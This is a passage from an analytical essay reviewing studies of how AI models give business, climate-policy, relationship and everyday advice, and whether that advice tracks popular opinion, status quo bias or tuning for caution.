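Abrahamson's account also helps explain why a count of endorsements is a poor measure of good advice. The people who write most about a technique often have something to sell. They can generate thousands of articles before anyone knows whether the technique works, and all of those articles can end up in a training corpus. Researchers can test whether models follow discourse popularity without judging the quality of their advice. If models do follow it, one trained only on text from 1980 should recommend quality circles more readily than one trained only on text from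 1990, even for the same factory.

Models can repeat human mistakes even when the correct method is widely available. In the *newsvendor problem*, a seller must decide how much stock to order before knowing the demand. Textbooks give the correct formula, but people tend to order too little of high-profit goods and too much of low-profit ones. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found that models made the same errors and adjusted their orders toward recent demand even more than people did.

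### Models in a strategy simulation

A model's leanings in a forced choice are weak evidence of how well it would run a company. Csaszar (2026) argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI can do strategy, but not by having a chief executive ask a model for the firm's next move. In Csaszar's view, strategy must first become verifiable, so that people can check decisions against outcomes.

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) uses Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery maker for eight years and divides a limited research budget between two technologies. An established battery brings in about 80 percent of revenue at the start, but its sales drop around the fourth year. A newer device, the supercapacitor, needs years of investment before customers want it, after which its sales can grow very fast. The business declines if the player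 ignores the supercapacitor, but investing heavily in it too early can bankrupt the division.

The researchers tested 34 models on a business simulation and compared their results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. Because the models' training data might have included material about the simulation, the researchers renamed the company, its products and its customers. This seems to have worked, since four of six models could explain the original simulation in detail but none gave relevant advice about the renamed one.

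A composite score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the student average. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below that average. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made relatively high profits but neglected the new technology. In one run, GPT-5 paused all research on it because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements."

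Allen and McDonald describe this as a decline in newer models, but release dates don't fully explain it. According to the version dates in their list, o3 did badly, but o4-mini, which came out the same day in April 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4, which came out a month later, both did well. The newest models in the study are from late 2025, so the results don't show how the stronger models of 2026 would do.

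The composite score also favors growth. Nobody told the players whether to maximize profit, revenue or the new business, and choosing among these is a contested tradeoff. Across the models' runs, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology correlated at 0.76, so a model that put profit first would tend to score worse on two of the three measures. An owner who planned to sell the company in eight years might care most about its future growth, while one who lived off its profits might prefer GPT-5's approach.

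But a different goal can't fully explain GPT-5's weak performance. In the standard version, the simulation fires managers for repeated losses or badly wrong sales forecasts, and the weaker frontier models' runs tended to end early. When the researchers told the models to focus on the emerging technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still trailed the best results from the original prompt. The same instruction made o3-mini overinvest in the new technology and get fired sooner.

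The comparison with students is less certain. The students were taking a course on innovation that covered this dilemma, which probably helped them. They also played at home, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the later classes used AI.

The best results in this simulation usually came from investing in a new technology before it overtook the old one, while protecting the core business. Investing early has long been a standard recommendation for established firms in books and courses on disruptive innovation, so doing well didn't require departing from popular advice. GPT-5 did worse partly because it ignored the advice to invest early.

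This is also the reverse of the trendslop result. When forced to choose, ChatGPT preferred exploration and the long term. When it managed a battery company and was given budgets and sales figures, GPT-5 mostly protected current profits. The two studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model, so the contrast isn't exact. But a model that prefers the long term in a one-sentence choice won't necessarily invest for the long term when it has to give up profit.

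### Predicting which ventures will succeed

In a simulation, the designers decide what works. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) instead tested models' predictions against real outcomes. The researchers chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. The models received an anonymous summary of each project, about 500 words long. They compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and predicted which project would raise more. The researchers registered the predictions before the results were known.

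The researchers gave the same summaries to 346 managers and to three investors with MBA training. Each manager judged three pairs of projects, while each investor ranked all 30 projects on camera without using AI.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
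| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The best human's accuracy is 67 percent in the paper's results but roughly 60 percent in its introduction and discussion, which makes the gap look larger. With only 30 projects, the difference in correlation between Gemini and the best investor was not significant at the usual 5 percent level (*p* = 0.063). Gemini's lead over the combined managers was significant (*p* = 0.001). On a second set of 26 projects, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, but the strongest models from the first set still did well.

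The people looked better when measured by the total their top five projects raised. The managers' top five raised 85 percent as much as the actual top five, compared with 50 percent for the best investor's. But two projects, a finger-worn computer controller and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78 percent of the actual top five's total, so this measure mostly depends on including those two.

The published list of projects can be used to check how much insight the task required. Seventeen projects were apps, software or websites, and 13 were physical products. A rule that physical products always raise more correctly orders 87 percent of the pairs that contain one of each. With coin flips for the remaining pairs, the rule gets about 69 percent of all pairs right, slightly more than the best investor, and its rank correlation with the results is about 0.63. This comparison favors the rule,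 because it is easy to find a good rule after seeing the results. Still, someone familiar with Kickstarter could have guessed it in advance. Gemini did better than the rule, so it must have picked up on more than this distinction, but much of the models' advantage over people could come from knowing what kinds of project usually succeed on Kickstarter.

That knowledge is a kind of prior, and it helped here. A forecaster who started with a strong belief that gadgets raise more money than apps would have done better than one who judged each pitch only on its details. The outcome also measured popularity, because a project wins by attracting money from the public, so a model that had absorbed popular taste from the web would have an advantage in predicting it.

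The retailer's decision depends on shoppers' tastes, but also on the chain's costs, its rivals' reactions and the owner's ability to carry out the plan, and the Kickstarter summaries didn't test those other factors. Access to a model may not improve the owner's own judgment. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment in which 348 people evaluated startups, using a model changed how they thought about the problem but didn't make their predictions significantly more accurate.

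## Public policy advice

Governments usually have a policy in place already, so a request for policy advice often asks whether to change it. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the chatbot advises keeping it.

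### The Waterloo experiment

*Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested 11 models on questions about policy, cars, recipes and home heating. The researchers wrote 7,548 queries and put each one to at least six of the models, for a total of 54,888 prompts.

The policy questions were the controlled part of the study. The researchers combined four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings to make 24 scenarios. They varied the size of the tradeoff in each scenario from 1 to 100 percent in whole-number steps, and presented the plan at each step once as a new initiative and once as already in place. This produced 4,800 prompts per model and 28,800 replies from six models. Another model sorted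 the replies into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

On average, the models advised going ahead with 70 percent of existing plans and 34 percent of new ones. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. The researchers also report that the odds of the models recommending a plan were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) describes this as "7.5 times more likely", but 70 percent is only about twice 34 percent.

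Rates of 70 and 34 percent give an odds ratio of about 4.5, not 7.5. The two figures can both be right if 7.5 compares answers within similar groups of questions. For example, if making a plan the status quo raises approval from 55 to 90 percent in half the scenarios and from 12 to 50 percent in the other half, the odds rise about 7.5-fold in each half, but average approval rises from 33 to 70 percent.

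The range of tradeoffs also gives a rough estimate of how much a model's approval depends on a plan already being in place. Suppose every tradeoff worked like the turbines', and a model approved any plan that gave up less than a certain share of the emissions savings. Because the losses were spread evenly from 1 to 100 percent, approval rates of 70 percent for existing plans and 34 percent for new ones would mean cutoffs at those same percentages. An existing plan could then give up 36 percentage points more of the savings than a new one and still win approval. Real answers are messier, since the chatbot in the example rejected a new pause that gave up only 1 percent.

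### What the framing isolates

The gap between 70 and 34 percent is evidence of status quo bias, but it can't by itself show that models favor positions endorsed online. Both versions of the question involve the same birds, turbines and cost, and the same number of web pages favor protecting birds. A bias toward popular positions would therefore raise or lower approval in both versions and cancel out of the comparison. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) goes further than this in saying that chatbots are "more likely to recommend what is common or popular".

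Averaging the two rates in log-odds, as with the retailer's paired cases, gives the models' leaning on the plans themselves, equivalent to an approval rate of 52 percent. The models therefore had almost no leaning on average across the scenarios, though strong leanings on particular topics could have cancelled out.

The status quo bias may come from the training text, because people have the same bias and it shows in what they write. But that would be a general tendency to favor whatever policy is in place, not a preference for a particular one.

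A tendency to answer "no" could produce a similar pattern. In the turbine example, the chatbot in effect says no to both a new pause and a repeal. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models leaned toward "no" even when rewording the question made "yes" the equivalent answer. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, the models said "yes" to 70 percent of existing plans, which would count against this explanation if the questions asked whether to continue them.

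An older test avoids the problem by not asking yes-or-no questions. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeats William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser's classic experiment on people, in which a budget must be divided between highways and car safety. Each of 24 simulated decision-makers chose among four ways of dividing the money, and the experiment presented each division in turn as the current budget. All the models tested showed considerable status quo bias, though GPT-4o showed less.

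Some preference for existing policy is reasonable. Repealing a rule takes time and money, and the officials who adopted it may have known something that the prompt leaves out. Wynes accepts that favoring the status quo could be good in other areas, such as proven medical advice, but argues that climate policy needs change. Whether the bias does harm therefore depends on which policies are already in place, since it would favor keeping a carbon tax as much as keeping a fuel subsidy.

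Only 6.2 percent of the variation in the policy answers came from differences between models. That is surprisingly little, given that the six models in Pradhan and colleagues' study ranged from backing the user's view on policy to declining to give a verdict. Models may treat existing policies similarly even when they respond differently to a user's opinions.

### Cars, recipes and home heating

Outside policy, the Waterloo study found much weaker evidence of status quo bias.

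| Subject | Finding | Evidence of status quo bias |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Models approved 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones | Strong |
| Cars | Models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car if the user's old car was electric | Tentative |
| Recipes | 40% of suggestions were vegetarian or vegan | No strong sign |
| Home heating | 21% of suggestions were heat pumps | No strong sign |

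The researchers call the car result tentative. A driver's old car is also evidence of their needs. Someone who already owns an electric car probably has somewhere to charge the next one, so recommending another could be sensible. The turbine question is a better test because the pause costs the same and protects the same number of birds whether or not it is already policy.

The recipe and heating results show that status quo bias doesn't affect all advice equally, but they don't rule out a popularity prior. Ruling it out would require knowing how common vegetarian recipes and heat pumps are in online advice.

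### Why electric-car advice lags behind sales

According to the University of Waterloo, the models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada. But in both countries, they recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them, and Wynes says the same was true almost everywhere. Norway's rate is very hard to match, since electric cars make up 94 percent of new car sales there, according to OsloMet's *These people are most sceptical about electric cars*.

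One possible reason for the lag is that most of the training text is out of date. Suppose electric cars' share of sales in a country rises steadily from zero to 50 percent over ten years, and a model learns equally from text written in each of those years. If each year's text reflects that year's sales, the model will recommend electric cars about 25 percent of the time, even if its training data runs up to yesterday, because recent text is only a small part of the total. If this explains the lag, telling the model the current sales figures should reduce it, and the lag should be small in countries where sales have hardly changed for years.

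Popularity in text could also cause a lag, even if the text is recent. People write about the cars they own as well as the cars they buy, and only 30 percent of Norway's passenger cars are electric. OsloMet reports that many Norwegians remain skeptical of electric cars, so current writing may contain more doubts than the sales figures suggest. A model that followed such writing would keep recommending electric cars too rarely, even after learning the latest sales figures. The two explanations overlap, because an old article praising diesel cars is still an endorsement. Researchers could separate them by counting endorsements by year and checking whether the models' advice matches recent articles or the whole collection.

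The models may instead be cautious. Running out of power far from a charger is more memorable than paying a slightly higher fuel bill, and human raters may have rewarded advice that avoids that risk. In the experiments PsyPost describes, models favored inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. If post-training made models cautious in this way, a base model should lag less than its post-trained version. The lag should also shrink when a user says that they have a charger at home and rarely drive far. But if caution means choosing what most people choose, it can't explain the Norwegian result, because the petrol car is the unusual choice in Norway.

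The Norwegian result also counts against the idea that models simply exaggerate the most common local choice. A model that did so would recommend electric cars to Norwegians more than 94 percent of the time. Part of the shortfall may be ordinary error, though, because errors around a 94 percent target can fall much further below it than above it.

Sales are also an imperfect standard for advice. People who already know they want an electric car may never ask a chatbot, so an electric car could be a worse fit for those who do ask than for the average buyer. The Waterloo team objects that emissions need to fall faster than current sales allow. That objection concerns what models should recommend and doesn't explain why they lag.

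### Incremental proposals, then and now

In an earlier study, researchers asked models for solutions without saying what was already in place. Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025) reports that Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2. All four are now long out of date. Three researchers each asked every chatbot 14 questions about each of nine environmental problems, from deforestation to marine plastic, and collected 1,512 replies.

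The chatbots mostly proposed incremental solutions that would leave economic and political systems largely unchanged. They emphasized government policy and rarely mentioned investors. Van der Ven was surprised by how often they recommended public awareness and education, despite what he calls overwhelming evidence that awareness doesn't work. In *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, he warns that uncritical users may support ineffective measures.

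Awareness campaigns could be an example of popular advice that fits the problem badly, since they offend almost no one and appear in many reports. But only a comparison with human writing could show whether the chatbots recommended them more often than people do. Calling a proposal "incremental" also requires a judgment about how much change is possible, so an activist might consider a carbon tax modest while a finance minister considers it drastic.

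Newer models can sound more ambitious. In a sample reply from Peter and colleagues, a model was asked for the best concrete action on climate and called for a rapid worldwide move to 100 percent renewable energy, supported by energy efficiency and carbon pricing. This would greatly change the energy supply, but it relies on familiar policies and leaves the economic system alone. Post-training shifted answers toward renewables in that study, so newer models may have replaced one conventional answer with another. Asking for a single concrete action also makes a model less likely to answer "raise awareness".

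### Greener than the public

If models followed public opinion, their answers about the environment should resemble the public's. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with a representative survey of 2,552 people in Germany. The models answered the same 17 questions in German. Seven were about feelings, such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit, and ten were about beliefs and priorities. Each group of questions produced a score from 0 to 10.

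Of the 31 models, 19 scored higher than the average German on both measures and four scored lower on both. Most differences were modest, with 22 models within one standard deviation of the German average. Both versions of xAI's Grok were among the six lowest-scoring models. The researchers found no systematic link between a model's scores and its size, age or country of origin.

The training text is one possible source of these attitudes. In the web corpora that Ceron and colleagues analyzed, documents supporting more environmental protection outnumbered those opposing it by roughly 4 to 1. But a ratio of documents can't be compared directly with an average survey score, and Ceron and colleagues didn't test the questions Kunkel's team used. To test the link, someone would have to count endorsements of the survey's own statements in the training text, preferably in German.

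Expert opinion is another possible explanation. Kunkel and colleagues think the models' attitudes largely reflect the scientific consensus on sustainability. This is plausible for a statement such as "climate change also threatens the foundations of life here in Germany", which scientists can assess. It is less plausible for the statement that everyone should accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment, because evidence alone can't settle how much comfort people should give up. The scores combine both kinds of statement. If models were greener than the public only on the factual ones, that would support the expert-opinion explanation.

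On one question, most models were less green than the experts at Germany's environment agency, where two of the researchers work. The agency puts the climate damage from a metric ton of carbon dioxide at 300 euros, while most models said emitting a ton should cost between 50 and 200 euros. Eleven gave answers of up to 100 euros, roughly in line with the price of European emission permits, which averaged 73 euros in 2025. They may have been repeating that familiar price. The researchers warn against reading too much into these answers, because models handle large numbers poorly and the questions may have confused them.

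Tuning could also make models greener. Several of the models were versions of Sauerkraut, a group of open models built on a shared Llama base, and their answers varied more than those of other models. Kunkel and colleagues suggest that this was because they were fine-tuned differently. If so, developers can change a model's environmental attitudes without changing its pretraining text. *Personality testing of large language models* summarizes earlier work which found that models leaned toward the views of more educated, wealthier and more liberal Americans, especially after tuning on human feedback. But educated people also write much of the text that models learn from, so the same leaning could begin in pretraining and grow during tuning. In *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues compared models with a 2024 international climate survey and found no significant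 bias toward specific demographic groups.

Questions on which experts disagree with most writers would separate these three sources better than environmental questions, on which web text, scientists and probably many raters all lean the same way. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) tests models' votes on policies where experts largely agree, including free trade, genetically modified crops and fluoride in drinking water. If the public and people writing online are more skeptical of one of these than experts are, a model that supports it is probably not just following popular opinion. Testing its base model too would show whether the support began before tuning.

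Users don't always get a model's default attitude. Kunkel and colleagues told three models that the user had a certain job, such as chief financial officer or employee of an environmental group, and measured how far the two attitude scores moved. The average distance was 0.74 points for GPT-5.2, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attitudes can also shift during a conversation. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) covers a report that chatbots give way on climate when users push back.

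A model is also an unreliable guide to what the public thinks. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. The models made American climate opinion look less diverse than it was. A staffer who used a model instead of a poll could underestimate the opposition to a policy or miss a group that supports it.

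Models that express green attitudes don't always give green advice, either. In *MillStone* (2025), models unanimously took the "pro" side on vegetarianism and chose it 98 percent of the time on alternative energy. But the models in the Waterloo study suggested meatless recipes only 40 percent of the time and heat pumps 21 percent. The two studies used different models and questions, and *MillStone*'s models were also unanimously "pro" on golf and *Pokémon Go*, so their answers may partly reflect a bias toward the word "pro". Attitude surveys also leave out what the user already has. A model can agree that Germany should do more for the climate, then advise a staffer to keep a policy that raises emissions because it is already in place.

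## Advice on everyday life

People often ask strangers online for advice about jobs, friends and partners. On Reddit, a website made up of forums called *subreddits*, readers vote on the replies, so the votes show which advice a community endorsed for a particular person's problem. The studies of business and policy advice had no such record.

### Growth before connection

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used the problems people posted but not the votes. It took 5,728 dilemmas from an existing dataset: 3,095 from a forum for advice from women, 1,760 from a careers forum, 484 from a friendship forum and 389 from a forum for advice from men. The dataset reduces each post to a situation and two options, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. For example, one person was choosing between moving to a city and staying in a small town.

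GPT-4o then labeled the main value behind each option in one to four words, such as "fulfillment" for the move and "stability" for staying. Two researchers checked 800 of these labels, and both accepted 92 percent.

This produced 2,288 different values, so the researchers grouped similar ones. A program converted each label into an embedding and clustered those that were close together, then GPT-4o named each cluster. The researchers repeated this process until four groups remained: benevolence and connection, exploration and growth, achievement and impact, and security and stability. "Perseverance in love", for instance, became part of "loyalty in relationship", then "commitment", and finally "benevolence and connection".

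GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to pick one option per dilemma without explaining why. Reversing the options left about 92.5 percent of the choices unchanged. For each pair of values, the researchers calculated how often a model chose one over the other, then averaged the results:

winning rate of growth = (rate against achievement + rate against security + rate against connection) ÷ 3

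A win for one value is a loss for another, so the four winning rates must average 50 percent. The differences that Chen and colleagues report between values therefore imply these approximate rates:

| Value | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and growth | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| Achievement and impact | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Security and stability | 51% | 48% | 52% |
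| Benevolence and connection | 43% | 41% | 38% |

All three models ranked connection last. They mildly preferred growth, but its lead over achievement was never statistically significant. The gap between growth and connection was 7 to 13 percentage points on the women's forum and 32 to 35 on the friendship forum. According to the paper, the models preferred growth to connection on every forum, though DeepSeek's preference on the men's forum wasn't statistically significant.

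The paper doesn't compare the models' choices with what commenters favored. It shows that the models lean toward growth, but the commenters may have leaned the same way or even more strongly. Researchers could find out by sorting the top-voted comments under each post by the option they support.

The results also don't show that models undervalue connection. People usually ask for advice about a friendship because something has gone wrong. If a friend keeps lying, choosing connection may mean putting up with the lies, and a sensible adviser would often reject that. Researchers would need paired cases, as with the retailer, to distinguish a leaning against connection from good judgment. The friend would behave badly in one version and well in the other.

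### What a relationship forum endorses

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) examines 11,565 posts from the subreddit r/relationship_advice, dated October 2025 to January 2026. It compares the highest-voted substantial comment on each post with replies from four inexpensive models, which received only the text of the post and no instructions.

In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticized her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behavior and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and couples counseling.

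To measure such differences across thousands of replies, van Nuenen counted words:

leave ratio = leave words ÷ (leave words + stay words)

Leave words include "break up", "divorce" and "run", while stay words include "communicate", "forgive" and "compromise". A certainty ratio compares words such as "definitely" with hedges such as "maybe". The table also gives leave ratios for 153 high-consensus posts, where at least 70 percent of the substantial comments used leave-oriented language. Many of these posts described abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety.

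| Source of advice | Certainty ratio | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top comments | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, so they seem to have identified many of the same problems, but they did not tell people to act.

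A leave ratio of 0.37 doesn't mean that 37 percent of replies recommended leaving, because a long reply could advise a woman to leave and still use "communicate" several times. Human coders compared 50 pairs of replies and judged the commenter's advice more in favor of leaving in 76 percent of them. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly secure, but its size is less certain.

Van Nuenen puts most weight on the finding that the gap between models and commenters is widest where commenters agree most, and takes this as a sign that models have a fixed ceiling on how directive they will be. But every model's leave ratio rose on the high-consensus posts. The models' average rose from 0.30 to 0.46, and the commenters' from 0.58 to 0.87. The gap grew from 0.28 to 0.41, but the models' ratio stayed at about half the commenters'.

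The way the study selected these posts also widens the gap. It chose threads in which most commenters said to leave, and these will include some where the commenters overreacted. A model that judged every case correctly would look too cautious on those threads.

Another comparison in the paper avoids this problem. Among the 891 posts describing situations that all four models independently classified as harmful, the leave ratio was 0.64 for the top comments and 0.39 for the models. This gap of 0.25 is slightly smaller than the gap across all posts. The models were less directive than the forum throughout, but there is only weak evidence that this difference is greatest in the clearest cases.

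### One forum or the whole web

Models urge people to leave far less often than they would if they gave the advice this forum endorses most. Tuning for caution plausibly explains the difference. A company has much to lose if its model tells someone to end a marriage after hearing one side of the story, and raters may also prefer a gentler reply.

It is often hard to tell whether AI advice follows caution or popular opinion, because the safe choice is usually the conventional one. The social scientist Sandra Matz, quoted in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, argues that AI nudges people toward more conventional choices. The cautious and popular answers differ on the relationship forum, so it is a useful place to test which one AI advice follows.

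The models can also give the forum's kind of advice when asked. In a test on 500 posts, van Nuenen told them to respond as forum commenters. The gap between the models and the forum shrank by 38 percent for exit recommendations and 48 percent for hedging. DeepSeek told one person to "DUMP HER". But the models favored validating feelings over giving permission to act even more than before, and GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. Some of the difference therefore comes from the models' default way of answering rather than a lack of information about what the forum would say.

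However, opinion across the whole web may be more relevant than opinion on the forum. Counselors, magazines and religious groups also publish relationship advice, and much of it may recommend talking first. Van Nuenen describes the forum as an extreme baseline, because its voting system rewards blunt, confident verdicts.

As an invented example, suppose the forum supplies 10 percent of the relationship advice in a training corpus and has a leave ratio of 0.58, while everything else has a ratio of 0.27. The overall ratio is (0.1 × 0.58) + (0.9 × 0.27), or about 0.30, the same as the four models' average. A model could therefore match popular opinion across the web exactly and still recommend leaving much less often than the forum does.

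Van Nuenen acknowledges that the study can't separate safety tuning from this kind of averaging, but argues that the wider gap on high-consensus posts fits tuning better. Averaging could also widen the gap. If advice to leave becomes only a little more common on counselors' websites in serious cases but much more common on the forum, the average will fall further below the forum's rate.

The whole-web explanation also has a problem, because a base model's predictions depend on context. Given a post written for this forum, the model should continue with something like the forum's blunt advice, not a blend of everything on the web. If a chatbot gives the blend, later training or the chat format has probably changed which documents influence its answers.

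Testing base models would help settle this. If a base model recommends leaving about as often as the forum does and its tuned version doesn't, tuning is responsible. If both have a ratio near 0.30, the whole-web explanation looks better. The differences between the four tuned models already suggest that web text isn't the only influence, since DeepSeek's leave ratio is twice Ministral's.

Models put connection last in one study and recommend talking things over in the other, but the two studies don't measure the same preference, since leaving a controlling partner serves security more than growth. Their formats also differ. A model that must choose between ending a friendship and keeping it can't suggest a conversation, as it might if it could answer freely.

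Neither the forum nor the models provide a standard for good advice. Commenters can't check what a poster left out or whether the poster can afford to leave. They also tend to be most certain about familiar kinds of stories. About 28 percent of the high-consensus posts were about controlling behavior, compared with 8 percent of all posts. Still, advice to communicate better could be much worse than the forum's advice for a woman whose husband times her shopping.

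### The same answer from 65 models

*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports that Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions and recorded 127,918 answers. The study is one person's work, but an independent recount of the data found the same pattern with slightly different figures.

| Question | Most common answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| What to study | Computer science | 90% |
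| Where to put $10,000 | An index fund | 98% of those that named an investment |
| Which book will change your life | *Man's Search for Meaning* | 73% |

The investment figure excludes answers that didn't name an investment. If 40 percent of the answers had asked about the user's debts or plans instead of naming one, only 59 percent of all answers would have recommended an index fund.

The figures also pool all 65 models, so the 73 percent for *Man's Search for Meaning* could mean that each model names it 73 percent of the time, or that about 47 models always name it and the rest never do. A user who wanted a different book could sometimes get one by asking the same model again in the first case, but would have to switch models in the second.

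Collier used the models directly, without the instructions or memory that a chatbot app may add. Artificial Advice, a similar project, lists further differences from ordinary use in its *Methodology*. Its models have no web search, and its prompts push for a single answer without follow-up questions, whereas a real student asking what to study might first be asked which subjects they enjoy. Another model then sorts the answers into categories and can misclassify hedged answers.

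Models agree much less on some questions. In Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026), 12 models answered requests for a "top three", such as things to do in a city. Each model got full credit for naming an item in the same position as the consensus of the other 11, and half credit for naming it in a different position. Scores ranged from 0.32 for Claude Haiku to 0.59 for a DeepSeek model, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. When asked what color to paint a bedroom, Gemini suggested terracotta, while the others chose green, cream or greige. Ranking three items gives models more room to disagree than naming one, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Collier's percentages.

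### Agreeing with each other or with people

How often models agree with each other doesn't show whether they follow popular opinion. If writers were evenly split on whether to rent or buy a home, models that copied this split exactly would give matching answers only half the time. If every developer trained its model to tell people to pay off their debts first, the models would all agree, whatever most writers recommended.

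One explanation for the agreement Collier found is that the models are tuned in similar ways. KQED reports that Liwei Jiang, who led the Artificial Hivemind study, thinks models give similar replies because alignment favors safe, consensus-based answers.

Even if the models' favorite answer is the most popular one in text, the models may greatly exaggerate its lead. Suppose 30 percent of writers recommend computer science and five other subjects get 14 percent each. A model that matched the text would recommend computer science 30 percent of the time. If tuning or a low temperature raised each probability to the fifth power before rescaling, the model would recommend it 90 percent of the time, as Collier's models did. The five subjects preferred by the other 70 percent of writers would together get only 10 percent of the recommendations.

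Opinion about studying computer science seems to be changing. In September, Shibu (2026) reported in *Choose One of These 3 College Majors* that experts think a computer science degree is no longer enough to land a job after college. Two months later, The Irish Times published an advice column titled *Given AI, should students avoid studying computer science?* (2026).

The models may recommend computer science because they are repeating older advice, as they may be with electric cars. One DeepSeek model in the Magic Numbers test came out in July 2026 but had a knowledge cutoff of May 2025, and much of the text such models are trained on is older than that. If outdated text explains the recommendation, the models should make it less often when given recent articles about graduate hiring. If they make it just as often, they may have been tuned toward computer science, or they may still rate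 it a good choice in light of the new information.

The index fund result is harder to interpret, because experts and many online writers give the same advice. An index fund spreads money across all the companies in a market index, which makes it less risky than betting on a few stocks. Gupta (2026) writes in *Your Portfolio on AI* that finance professors have recommended such funds to the public for decades, with limited success. Gupta jokes that ChatGPT is a "Boglehead", a fan of Vanguard founder John Bogle. Bogleheads have written a great deal about index funds online, so a model could have learned the recommendation from them, from finance textbooks or from both.

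There is also evidence that the advice suits many of the people who get it. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied customers of a wealth management platform that had introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Using the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. The expected return investors gave up by holding too few different assets fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for those with the least diversified portfolios. The study compared customers who started using the assistant at different times, so its estimates could be off if people tended to start when they were already planning to diversify.

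Expert support for index funds doesn't extend to particular companies, though. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that models often recommended specific products, such as Vanguard or Fidelity index funds, without being asked to. The case for diversification can't explain why a model names Vanguard rather than a smaller company with an equally cheap fund, but Vanguard's being better known could. The choice of company is therefore a better test of whether popularity influences recommendations than the choice of an index fund.

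Neely reports that when Collier's models were told to avoid the obvious answer, they mostly moved to the same second answer. If a popularity prior explains this, that answer should be the one that writers endorse second most often. Researchers could check this for books by counting recommendations in an open training corpus, leaving out mentions in sales listings and course catalogs. If the models' second choice ranked fortieth in that count, popularity would be a poor explanation for it, even if all 65 models agreed.

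## When popular advice is good advice, and what changes a model's answer

A model that gives the most common recommendation may be giving good advice. Index funds are popular with online writers, and they also suit many of the people who ask how to invest. The weight popular opinion deserves depends on how it became popular and how much the user has said about their situation.

### The case for starting from popular opinion

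Suppose the retailer asks whether to build a premium brand or cut costs, and says nothing about the stores. The argument for giving the common answer has four premises:

1. A typical writer on retail strategy is right more often than wrong.
2. Writers reach their views separately, so each endorsement adds information.
3. The owner's chain resembles the businesses they wrote about.
4. The owner has given no facts that point the other way.

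If all four are true, the majority's choice is the best available guess, and a model that ignored it would be discarding evidence.

In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed how powerful this kind of evidence can be with his *jury theorem*, which concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is right. If each member independently has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

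If three advisers are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right when all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 65 percent. The table shows how often the majority is right in larger groups and with less accurate advisers.

| Number of advisers | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 50% | Each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
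| 3 | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

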